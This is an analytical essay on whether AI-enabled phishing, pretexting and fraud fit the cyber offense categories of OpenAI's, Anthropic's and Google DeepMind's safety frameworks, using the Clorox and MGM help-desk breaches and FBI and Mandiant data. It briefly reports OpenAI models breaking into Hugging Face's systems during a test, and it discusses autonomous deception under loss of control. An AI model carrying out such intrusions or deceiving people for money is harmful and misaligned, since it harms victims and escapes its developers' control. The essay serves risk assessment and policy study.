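# Whether AI-enabled social engineering, phishing and fraud belong in the cyber offense hazard category

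## What social engineering is and what a hazard category decides

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. Fraudsters, spies and hackers use it, and AI systems can now write the messages, carry on the conversations and imitate the voices it depends on. AI developers and governments sort dangerous AI capabilities into categories. One is cyber offense, which covers gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, or disrupting or damaging them. They disagree about whether deceiving the users of those systems belongs in this category too, a difficulty that predates AI.

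### A phone call to a help desk

On 11 August 2023, someone phoned the help desk of Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, and asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a service through which staff sign in to company software. A contractor, Cognizant, ran the desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes what Clorox later alleged in court. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. When the caller said the account's multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of the password, often a code sent to a phone) was not working, the agent reset that too. Two more calls that day led to another round of resets, and the agent also changed the phone number that received the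 codes. According to Clorox, nobody ever checked who was calling. In a transcript in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the agent tells a caller who has no password, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

The attacker entered Clorox's network only at this point, by logging in with the new credentials. They gathered information about the company, picked out a second employee who worked in IT security, and called the help desk again to take over that person's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its damages at $380 million. Cognizant replies that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk job and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The dispute is still open. A California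 judge threw out one of Clorox's claims in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead, as Atkins reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026).

The login was a cyberattack on any definition, since the attacker had no right to be in the network. The phone calls are harder to classify. The agent had the authority to reset passwords, the software worked as intended, and the attacker exploited no flaw in any code. Yet without the calls there would have been no login. Classifying by result makes the whole sequence one attack that began with the first call, while classifying by technique makes it a confidence trick followed by an intrusion.

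If the same caller had instead phoned the accounts department and used the same cover story to talk a clerk into paying a false invoice, the call would have taken much the same skill, but nobody would have entered a computer system. An AI model that could manage the first call could presumably manage the second, which makes it hard to decide which hazard category the test for this ability belongs in.

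The Clorox calls followed a known pattern. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory that the two US agencies and their foreign partners last updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. The group's members work over several calls. They first find out what a help desk requires for a password reset, then collect those details about a particular employee, partly from social media and leaked databases, and finally call to ask for the reset. Their aim is initial access, the stage of an intrusion in which the attacker first gets into the target's systems. The group then steals data for extortion, and sometimes encrypts the victim's files and demands a ransom.

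### Kinds of attack, sorted by what the attacker wants

Official definitions of social engineering differ in scope. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *social engineering* collects several from different government publications. The narrowest covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, "that can be used to attack systems or networks". The broadest covers deceiving someone to obtain sensitive information, gain unauthorised access or commit fraud. A romance scam fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. The broad definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether social engineering belongs in the cyber offense category.

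The common types of social engineering can conveniently be sorted by the purpose of the deception. The descriptions below draw on *Social Engineering (security)*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, and on the definitions in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Term | What the attacker does | What the attacker wants |
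|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Sends deceptive messages to many people, usually in the name of a real institution | Information, above all passwords and bank details; a password may then give access |
| Spear phishing | Writes the same kind of message for one chosen target, with personal details to make it plausible | Access or information, sometimes money |
| Pretexting | Deceives someone through an invented identity or situation, such as posing as an employee to a help desk | Any of the three; access in the Clorox case |
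| SIM swap | Persuades a mobile carrier to move the victim's number to the attacker's phone | Access to accounts that send security codes by text |
| Voice cloning | Generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of it | Often money, sometimes access |
| Business email compromise | Takes over or imitates a business's email or phone lines so that someone sends a payment to the wrong account | Money |
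| Romance scam | Builds a false relationship and then asks for help | Money, sometimes personal information |
| Investment scam | Sells a false investment, often with invented profits on a fake trading site | Money |

The table makes the sorting look neater than it is. Phishing, pretexting and voice cloning are methods that a criminal can use for almost any purpose. The FBI describes criminals who use cloned voices to ask a company's staff for a wire payment, or to pose as a relative begging for help. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, and it thinks they generally aim to get into private computer networks. Business email compromise has a fixed aim, but by the bureau's definition the criminal may use either social engineering or computer intrusion, so one case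 can involve a hacked mailbox and another only a persuasive email.

The FBI's own categories show how hard these crimes are to classify. The bureau separates "cyber threats" from cyber-enabled fraud, which is fraud that uses computers or networks, whether or not anyone breaks into a system. It lists SIM swapping as a cyber threat, alongside ransomware and malware, even though it defines SIM swapping as the use of "unsophisticated social engineering techniques" on phone companies. Business email compromise may begin with a hacked account, but the bureau counts it as fraud. Phishing, the most common complaint of 2025 with 191,561 reports, seems to be in neither group. It is missing from the list of cyber threats, and it is not among the sixteen crime types whose complaints add up exactly to the fraud total.

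Part of the explanation may be that each complaint can have only one crime type. If a phishing message leads to a large theft, analysts have reason to file the complaint under the theft. That would fit the average losses of about $1,100 per phishing complaint and about $123,000 per business email compromise complaint. A count by crime type is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals use a given method.

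### What happens when a framework names a risk

For AI developers, the choice of category also matters because of their frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which severe risks a developer tests its most capable models for, and what it does when a model reaches a limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, covers the cyber part of these policies in its guide *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Every member has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but how much of social engineering falls in that category is an open question.

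After naming a risk, a developer usually first works out who might misuse a model, what steps they would take, and at which steps attackers now get stuck. It then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. The Forum notes that developers often run these before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Tests of intrusion skills include hacking puzzles and simulated company networks. Tests of social engineering include phishing simulations, which measure whether a model can persuade someone to download a malicious attachment or give away security information.

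A high score in such a test does not show that the model makes attackers more dangerous, since they may succeed without it. The important measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves an attacker's results over what was possible without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine.

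The developer then compares the results with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. Most cyber thresholds describe a capability. Amazon's, for example, is met when a model provides "material uplift" beyond other public research or tools that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The difference matters for social engineering because an outcome threshold can specify the harm to victims without specifying how the attacker causes it.

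Neither kind is exact. The Forum concedes that words like "significant" and "meaningful" leave developers to judge for themselves how much uplift is too much. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find that the industry's thresholds are fragmented, weakly tied to evidence and typically not based on a specific threat model. They want numerical thresholds, so that a developer can tell when a model is getting close to one. Their worked example is phishing, which they treat as a cyber risk without much discussion of whether it is one.

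When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add protections or restrict the model. It can train the model to withhold certain help, or filter and monitor users' requests to the deployed system. It can also take measures outside the model, such as sharing information with defenders. Developers report some of the evidence from cyber evaluations in model cards and system cards, the technical documents they publish about their models. Outsiders can then see which tests a developer ran and roughly compare one model with another.

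A risk can also get only part of this treatment. The Forum includes social engineering among the areas that cyber evaluations cover, then lists the abilities that would strongly indicate that a model has reached a threshold: planning attacks, finding unknown vulnerabilities, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. Deceiving people is not on that list, although the entry on planning includes collecting information about particular targets, which spear phishing also requires. The Forum does not present the list as complete, but a developer that followed it closely could find that its model was excellent at phishing and still have no clear reason to conclude that the model was closer to a threshold.

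### What happens when no framework names it

A developer can still act on a risk that its framework leaves out, for example by training its models to refuse requests for scam messages or closing the accounts of customers who run scams. But it has not publicly committed in advance to test for that risk or to hold a model back because of the results. Similarly, a framework can mention a risk without setting a threshold for it. When Jackson and colleagues surveyed the field, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" against cyber misuse and had set no cyber threshold, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying one.

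Categories also affect what people count. The FBI attached an "AI related" label to 22,364 complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Its three-year tables for victims aged sixty and over have no such figures for 2023 or 2024, because it was not yet recording them. AI-assisted fraud may well have been common in those years, but the tables cannot show a trend before 2025. The label also depends on the complaint mentioning AI, and the bureau believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may have been involved.

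One reason not to put every harm into a frontier framework is that the Forum describes these frameworks as policies for high-severity or extreme risks, and the evaluations and safeguards take money and staff time. Including a risk therefore implies that it could be that severe. Few people would dispute this for an attack that shuts down a power grid, but it needs an argument when the harm is a very large number of separate thefts from separate people.

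### Four answers

Developers, governments and researchers have given, or could give, four answers to the question of where AI-enabled social engineering belongs:

1. It is part of cyber offense, either as a way into computer systems or, in the case of large-scale fraud, as a cyber harm in itself.
2. It is part of harmful manipulation, the category some frameworks use for AI that changes people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways.
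3. It is a crime category of its own, alongside cyber offense and separate from it.
4. It belongs outside catastrophic-risk frameworks, with the ordinary law and company rules that already deal with fraud.

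## Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have placed social engineering since 2023

OpenAI has changed where it places social engineering more than Anthropic or Google DeepMind has. In 2023 it put social engineering under persuasion, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly described cyber risk as attacks on computer systems, and DeepMind added a separate level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

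### OpenAI's first framework put it under persuasion

OpenAI treated hacking and persuasion as separate risks before it had a framework. In its statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI said that a new team called Preparedness would track both, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that could copy themselves and adapt. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) turned this list into four tracked categories, in each of which a model would be rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI committed to release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if it scored high or below.

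The cyber category covered the use of a model for "cyber-exploitation to disrupt confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability of computer systems", which means reading or tampering with data without authorization, or stopping a system from working. The tasks that could raise a model's score were technical, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, moving through a network towards a goal, and avoiding detection.

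OpenAI rated a model low risk if it helped attackers only with work like translation or data analysis. It acknowledged that non-programming tasks slow attackers down considerably, but it considered the skills "not terribly specialized" and gave proficiency in English as an example. Yet fluent English is one of the main things a foreign fraudster would want from a chatbot.

Phishing does appear in the cyber category, where OpenAI explains the medium level. OpenAI says a gain in productivity would also help less capable groups that rely on purchased tools, phishing and other known methods. It mentions phishing there to describe who might benefit, not as a task on which it planned to score a model.

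The persuasion category came much closer to fraud. It concerned convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, and its levels compared a model with human persuaders:

- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human writing, or as a one-to-one conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", with effects on elections.
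- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI wrote that a model at the medium level would significantly aid "typical scams or spear phishers", much as hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce would. In a note later in the document, OpenAI counted evaluations of deception and social engineering as part of the persuasion category.

Under this scheme, an AI model's ability to make the Clorox phone calls would have counted as persuasion, and its ability to move through the network afterwards as cybersecurity. The scheme did not score the two together, so a model with a medium score in both could go on sale even if the combination allowed a worse attack than either ability alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact, and said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list compact.

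The persuasion scale also had a gap between medium and high, where much professional fraud would fall. Medium meant a model was roughly as persuasive as an average person, and high meant it could sway a country, so a model as convincing as an experienced con artist fit neither description. Because medium allowed release, OpenAI had in effect accepted that it might sell a model that gave real help to ordinary scammers. Filing social engineering under persuasion meant that OpenAI intended to test for it, but was unlikely to withhold a model because of the results unless the model could persuade people on a national scale.

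### Version 2 dropped persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels from every category, saying they had played no operational part in its work. The remark about scams and spear phishers was part of the medium level, so it would probably have disappeared even if OpenAI had kept persuasion.

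Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already risen to medium on persuasion. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, medium meant that a model could significantly aid typical scammers, so OpenAI stopped scoring this ability when its models were already that capable. The rating is limited evidence of actual harm, because the scale compared a model's persuasiveness with that of ordinary human writing. A text that shifts opinions as well as an op-ed does will not necessarily persuade a help desk to give out a password.

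The new cyber category is broader on its face than the old one. It covers a model's ability to assist in developing tools and executing operations for both defence and offence. It has two thresholds:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI's examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
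- **Critical:** the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

Neither threshold mentions phishing, scams or fraud. Some phishing arguably belongs under High anyway, but only when the deception leads into a computer system. OpenAI introduces its two examples with the word "including", so other bottlenecks could count, and writing a convincing personal message to each of ten thousand employees used to be a serious one. An automated operation against a company like Clorox might well need a call to the help desk. The harm OpenAI associates with this threshold, a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, also fits phishing fairly well. The argument doesn't extend to a false invoice that an accounts clerk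 simply pays, which is hard to describe as a cyber operation.

Version 2 does name social engineering elsewhere, in its "research categories" for capabilities that OpenAI wants to study but does not yet track with thresholds. One of these is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Here deceiving people is a step in a cyberattack, which is quite different from OpenAI's approach in 2023. However, the description covers only models that act by themselves, not a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a phishing email.

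What counts as cyber also affects how OpenAI can use a model internally, because a model at the High cyber level needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement. Its author was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set the cyber thresholds. Skill at deceiving people seems relevant to whether a company can control a model, but a high score for it would not trigger these safeguards unless it also counted as a cyber capability.

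### OpenAI's reason and the reaction

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. The first was severity. Version 2 deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI stated that persuasion risks did not fit its five criteria for tracking a capability, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. The second reason was that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's examples were its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

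The second reason applies better to political propaganda than to fraud. A record of where a video came from may help a voter or a journalist, but it would not have helped the Clorox help-desk agent, who was talking to a caller and had no file to inspect.

The same is true of most of the measures meant to replace the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. The investigations can cover phishing gangs, though usually only after they have started work. OpenAI had filed its social engineering tests under persuasion, but its explanation of the change discusses persuasion as a whole and does not mention those tests.

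The Model Spec also differs from a threshold because it sets out what a model should do, whereas a threshold depends on what the model could do if someone got round its refusals. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. As CNA summarises them, the parts on transparency and on helping people make their own decisions mainly protect the person using the model. In a scam, that person is the criminal, so the victim depends mostly on harm minimisation.

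Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It", that "Key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded." He also conceded that other developers were doing several of the things he criticised OpenAI for. This was true of persuasion, for which neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a threshold in April 2025. OpenAI was therefore giving up a commitment that neither competitor had ever made.

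### The compliance document brings manipulation back

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two frameworks. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires.

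On persuasion, however, the legal document has the wider scope. Its four categories are cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its threshold for harm is also far lower, as it includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.

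OpenAI defines cyber offense here as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Its examples include automatically discovering vulnerabilities, generating exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and scaling attacks. The upper two of the three tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. Tier 1 includes material technical help to active operations that use known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. AI-assisted phishing would probably fall in this lowest tier, if it counted as a technical method at all.

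The definition of harmful manipulation opens with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which could cover almost any scam. But the examples that follow are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. A romance scam has little in common with these. The definition does not strictly exclude it, but a reader guided by the examples would be unlikely to include it.

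OpenAI's chapter on risk tiers has an entry for harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, so there is no level at which the company would have to act. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. It also believes that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release. The category brings back persuasion under a new name. In 2023, persuasion had four defined levels and a plan for evaluations.

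The loss of control category covers autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model that tricked people out of their money with nobody directing it might therefore count, at least if theft includes theft by deception. If a criminal had instructed the model to do it, the same conduct would have to count as cyber offense or harmful manipulation, and it fits neither definition well.

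### The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026

OpenAI has since said it will change the Preparedness Framework again. In July 2026, during a test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical cyber threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress, now that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been largely hypothetical in 2023.

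In its August announcement, OpenAI said it wants the new version to bring together its safeguards for monitoring models, making them behave as intended, and isolating them from the internet during training. These mostly protect against what a model might do of its own accord. The announcement does not mention persuasion, phishing or fraud.

No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new internal processes, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Meanwhile, the company has kept using the existing cyber levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches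 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports findings including 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

These ratings don't show how well either model could deceive a help desk. That may make little difference to the safeguards on a Critical model, which already faces the strictest ones OpenAI has. It matters more for a model that is poor at finding software flaws but very good at talking to people, because the cyber thresholds give OpenAI little reason to restrict it.

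### Anthropic's concern with destructive attacks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model, which is about the same as OpenAI's threshold.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, has the policy's most specific wording on cyber risk. It describes "cyber operations" as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware, or running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for cyber operations, which it treated as a capability to investigate with outside experts and specialised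 tests.

Spear phishing could fall under the last of those examples because intrusions often begin with it, but it would count only as a means to a destructive attack. The wording does not cover fraud that involves no intrusion, because a scammer who empties a pensioner's savings account has neither destroyed a system nor broken into a network.

Anthropic did not fill this gap with commitments on persuasion. In a footnote to version 2, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left the question open because it judged that the capability was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI gave a different reason six months later, when it said that persuasion risks failed its criteria. In the meantime Anthropic dealt with scams through its usage policy, which forbids customers to use its models for fraud. Version 3 replaced version 2 in February 2026, so version 2 is best read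 as a guide to Anthropic's thinking in 2024 and 2025.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The announcement listed cyber offense, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as the risks covered, but not harmful manipulation. At that point, fraud therefore had no obvious place in the document outside cyber offense.

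### Google DeepMind's two possible places

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. The first version had two for cybersecurity. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

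DeepMind's level for opportunistic attacks came fairly close to everyday cybercrime. Criminals who attack poorly defended organisations often send phishing messages in bulk, so a model that automated these attacks from start to finish would presumably have to write the messages too. But the level concerned attacks on organisations, and DeepMind did not mention fraud against individuals.

In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber uplift level if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The definition doesn't specify the attacker's technique, so skill at deceiving help desks could count if it were a model's main contribution to a series of ransomware attacks. But the definition does require a cyberattack, so the old difficulty about false invoices and romance scams remains.

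Such cases might instead belong under harmful manipulation, which DeepMind added in the same version. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can manipulate people well enough to systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it. This must also result in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

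A long scam against one person would meet part of this description. In a romance or investment scam run by a chatbot, the victim talks to the model for weeks, comes to believe something false, and sends money because of it. Losing one's life savings is surely high stakes for the victim, although DeepMind may have had other contexts in mind. But the case fails the requirement of severe scale, because one victim's loss is far too small. A model that ran the same scam on hundreds of thousands of people might qualify if DeepMind added the losses together.

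Spear-phishing emails fit DeepMind's manipulation level less well, even when a criminal sends many of them. Each target reads one message and clicks, which is hardly a change of belief over the course of interactions with a model. If the criminal copies the model's text into an ordinary email, the target never interacts with the model. The manipulation level therefore suits slow, conversational fraud better than quick deception, and DeepMind's cyber level suits deception that ends in a serious intrusion. A quick deception that ends in a payment, such as a cloned voice asking for an urgent transfer, has no clear place under either level.

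| Document | What the cyber category emphasises | Where deceiving individuals fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Exploiting computer systems | Under persuasion, which names scams and spear phishers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Automated operations and exploitation of vulnerabilities | No tracked category names it; social engineering appears under Long-range Autonomy |
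| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Possibly under harmful manipulation, which has political examples and no tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 2, October 2024 | Destructive attacks, zero-days, malware and hidden intrusions | Only as a step in an intrusion; no commitments on persuasion |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Cyber offense as a category of its own | No separate manipulation category in the announcement |
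| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Automated opportunistic attacks; severe attacks by amateurs | Only as a step in an attack on an organisation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Help with high-impact attacks | Possibly under harmful manipulation, if the total harm is severe |

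## The case for cyber offense: intrusions often begin by deceiving a person

Network defenders have long counted deception as part of hacking. Their models of an attack start before the attacker touches the target's systems and include the email or phone call that lets the attacker in. A cyber category that covered only the technical steps would leave out the beginning of many attacks. The strength of this argument depends on how many attacks begin with deception, and on whether attackers who could not deceive anyone would get in some other way.

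### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known early model comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In 2011 three of its analysts, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, described an intrusion as a "kill chain" with seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attackers choose their targets and research them, for example by collecting staff email addresses.
2. Weaponization: they hide malicious code in something harmless-looking, such as a PDF.
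3. Delivery: they get it to the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by means of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back into the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts the attackers' server and waits for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attackers steal data, destroy it, or move on to other machines.

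Deception mostly occurs at the delivery stage, because someone has to open the attachment. The analysts also noted that at the exploitation stage, attackers can exploit the user instead of the software.

In the staged model of an attack, defenders can stop the attack by breaking any one stage. This is a fairly good reason to count deception as cyber offense, because an AI model that helps attackers through a stage where they used to fail makes the whole attack more likely to succeed. But the reasoning only applies to stages that attackers find difficult. Looking up an employee's job title is also reconnaissance, but it is so easy that help with it doesn't warrant a danger threshold. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when it rated help with translation as low risk.

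MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, from techniques, which are the ways of reaching them. In version 18, from October 2025, the catalogue for company networks had fourteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Attackers can skip tactics or return to them, so ATT&CK is less of a fixed sequence than the kill chain. Several of its techniques rely on deceiving people, and four of them matter most here:

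| Technique | Tactic in version 18 | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for Information | Reconnaissance | Tricks people into revealing passwords or other details for later use |
| Phishing | Initial Access | Sends messages or makes calls to get into the victim's systems |
| Impersonation | Defense Evasion | Poses as a trusted person or organisation so that the target does as asked |
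| Financial Theft | Impact | Takes the victim's money, through extortion, deception or technical means |

In October 2023, MITRE widened ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of cyberattacks, to include deception that may have no technical component. It added Impersonation, Financial Theft and phishing by voice. Financial Theft goes furthest in this direction, covering business email compromise and "pig butchering", an investment scam in which the criminal first spends weeks winning the victim's trust. ATT&CK therefore arguably covers the false invoice from the accounts-department example, even though it seemed to fall outside a cyber category.

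MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives only limited support for treating deception as a cyber offense hazard. MITRE built it to help defenders describe what they see, and it does not rank techniques by how dangerous they are. It includes buying a domain name, for example, which no AI developer would treat as a hazardous capability. The catalogue shows that security professionals regard deception as part of their subject, but a developer deciding what to test also needs to know, among other things, how much damage the deception leads to.

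### A help-desk call at MGM Resorts

The September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, an American casino and hotel company, shows how much can follow from one phone call. The public account of the first steps comes from vx-underground, a group that collects and publishes malware. It reported that the attackers found an MGM employee on LinkedIn (reconnaissance) and then spent ten minutes on the phone with the company's help desk (initial access).

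Most of what is known about the next steps comes from ALPHV, the ransomware group that claimed the attack, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate. ALPHV said it had collected passwords on the servers that connected MGM's network to Okta, the same sign-in service that Clorox used. ATT&CK calls this credential access. ALPHV also claimed the highest administrator rights in both Okta and MGM's Microsoft cloud, which would be privilege escalation. MGM shut down some of its Okta servers when it noticed the intruders, but ALPHV said they kept their other access. On 11 September the intruders encrypted more than a hundred servers, each of which could run many virtual machines. This was the impact stage, and it left guests with slot machines and room keys that didn't work.

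In a filing to investors that October, MGM estimated that the attack had reduced its earnings by about $100 million. It had also spent just under $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. The attackers took customers' personal data, including some Social Security and passport numbers.

The kill chain fits this attack poorly. The callers had no malicious file to build or deliver, and the help desk gave them what they would otherwise have needed an exploit to get. ATT&CK fits better because the call can be classified as impersonation and voice phishing, neither of which requires code.

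The call was only a small part of what the attackers had to do well. Once inside, they had to understand identity systems, move between cloud services and encrypt virtual servers without losing access. A developer would have to test a model on both the call and these later skills to understand how the attackers got in and how an intrusion becomes a $100 million loss. Probably the best practical reason to put both in one category is that a single team would then have to consider the whole sequence. Neither account suggests that the callers used AI.

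### How often intrusions begin this way

One famous case doesn't show how often intrusions begin with deception. Figures from companies that investigate break-ins are better evidence, but they support the argument less than one might expect. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, identified how attackers got in for many of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Software exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of these, according to Google (2026). Voice phishing was second at 11%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year.

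The full report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), also gives separate figures for ransomware and for attacks on cloud services. SecurityWeek reports the same cloud figures.

| Way in, 2025 | All intrusions | Cloud services | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% | Not listed |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% | Not listed |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 10% |
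| Earlier break-in by another group | 10% | Not listed | 30% |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% | Not listed | 10% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% | Not listed |
| Third party, such as a supplier | 5% | 17% | Not listed |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | Not listed | Not listed | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Voice and email phishing together account for 17% of all intrusions, about half the share of exploits. They account for 38% of cloud intrusions, more than six times the share of exploits. This is probably because a company's cloud services sit behind a login page and the provider maintains the underlying software. An attacker has more to gain from a valid account than from a flaw in the code. If companies keep moving their data to the cloud, deception may become more important even if the number of exploits keeps growing.

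The 17% also underestimates deception in general. Mandiant counts ClickFix under "other", although it uses a fake error message or security check to persuade people to run a harmful command on their own computers. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers who got their jobs with false or stolen identities, which is pretexting. Some stolen passwords must also have come from earlier phishing, but Mandiant often sees only the later login. In 16.5% of its cases, attackers used a technique that depends on a person opening a malicious file, far more than the share that began with an email.

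Ransomware fits the argument least well, because phishing of either kind was the direct way in for at most 3% of attacks. The largest group, 30%, began with an earlier break-in by someone else, who then sold or passed on the access. These first intruders mostly used compromised websites and malicious advertising, which often work by offering people disguised software. Many ransomware attacks may therefore still begin with deception, but this kind is mass-produced and needs little conversational skill, so a persuasive chatbot would not obviously make it much more effective.

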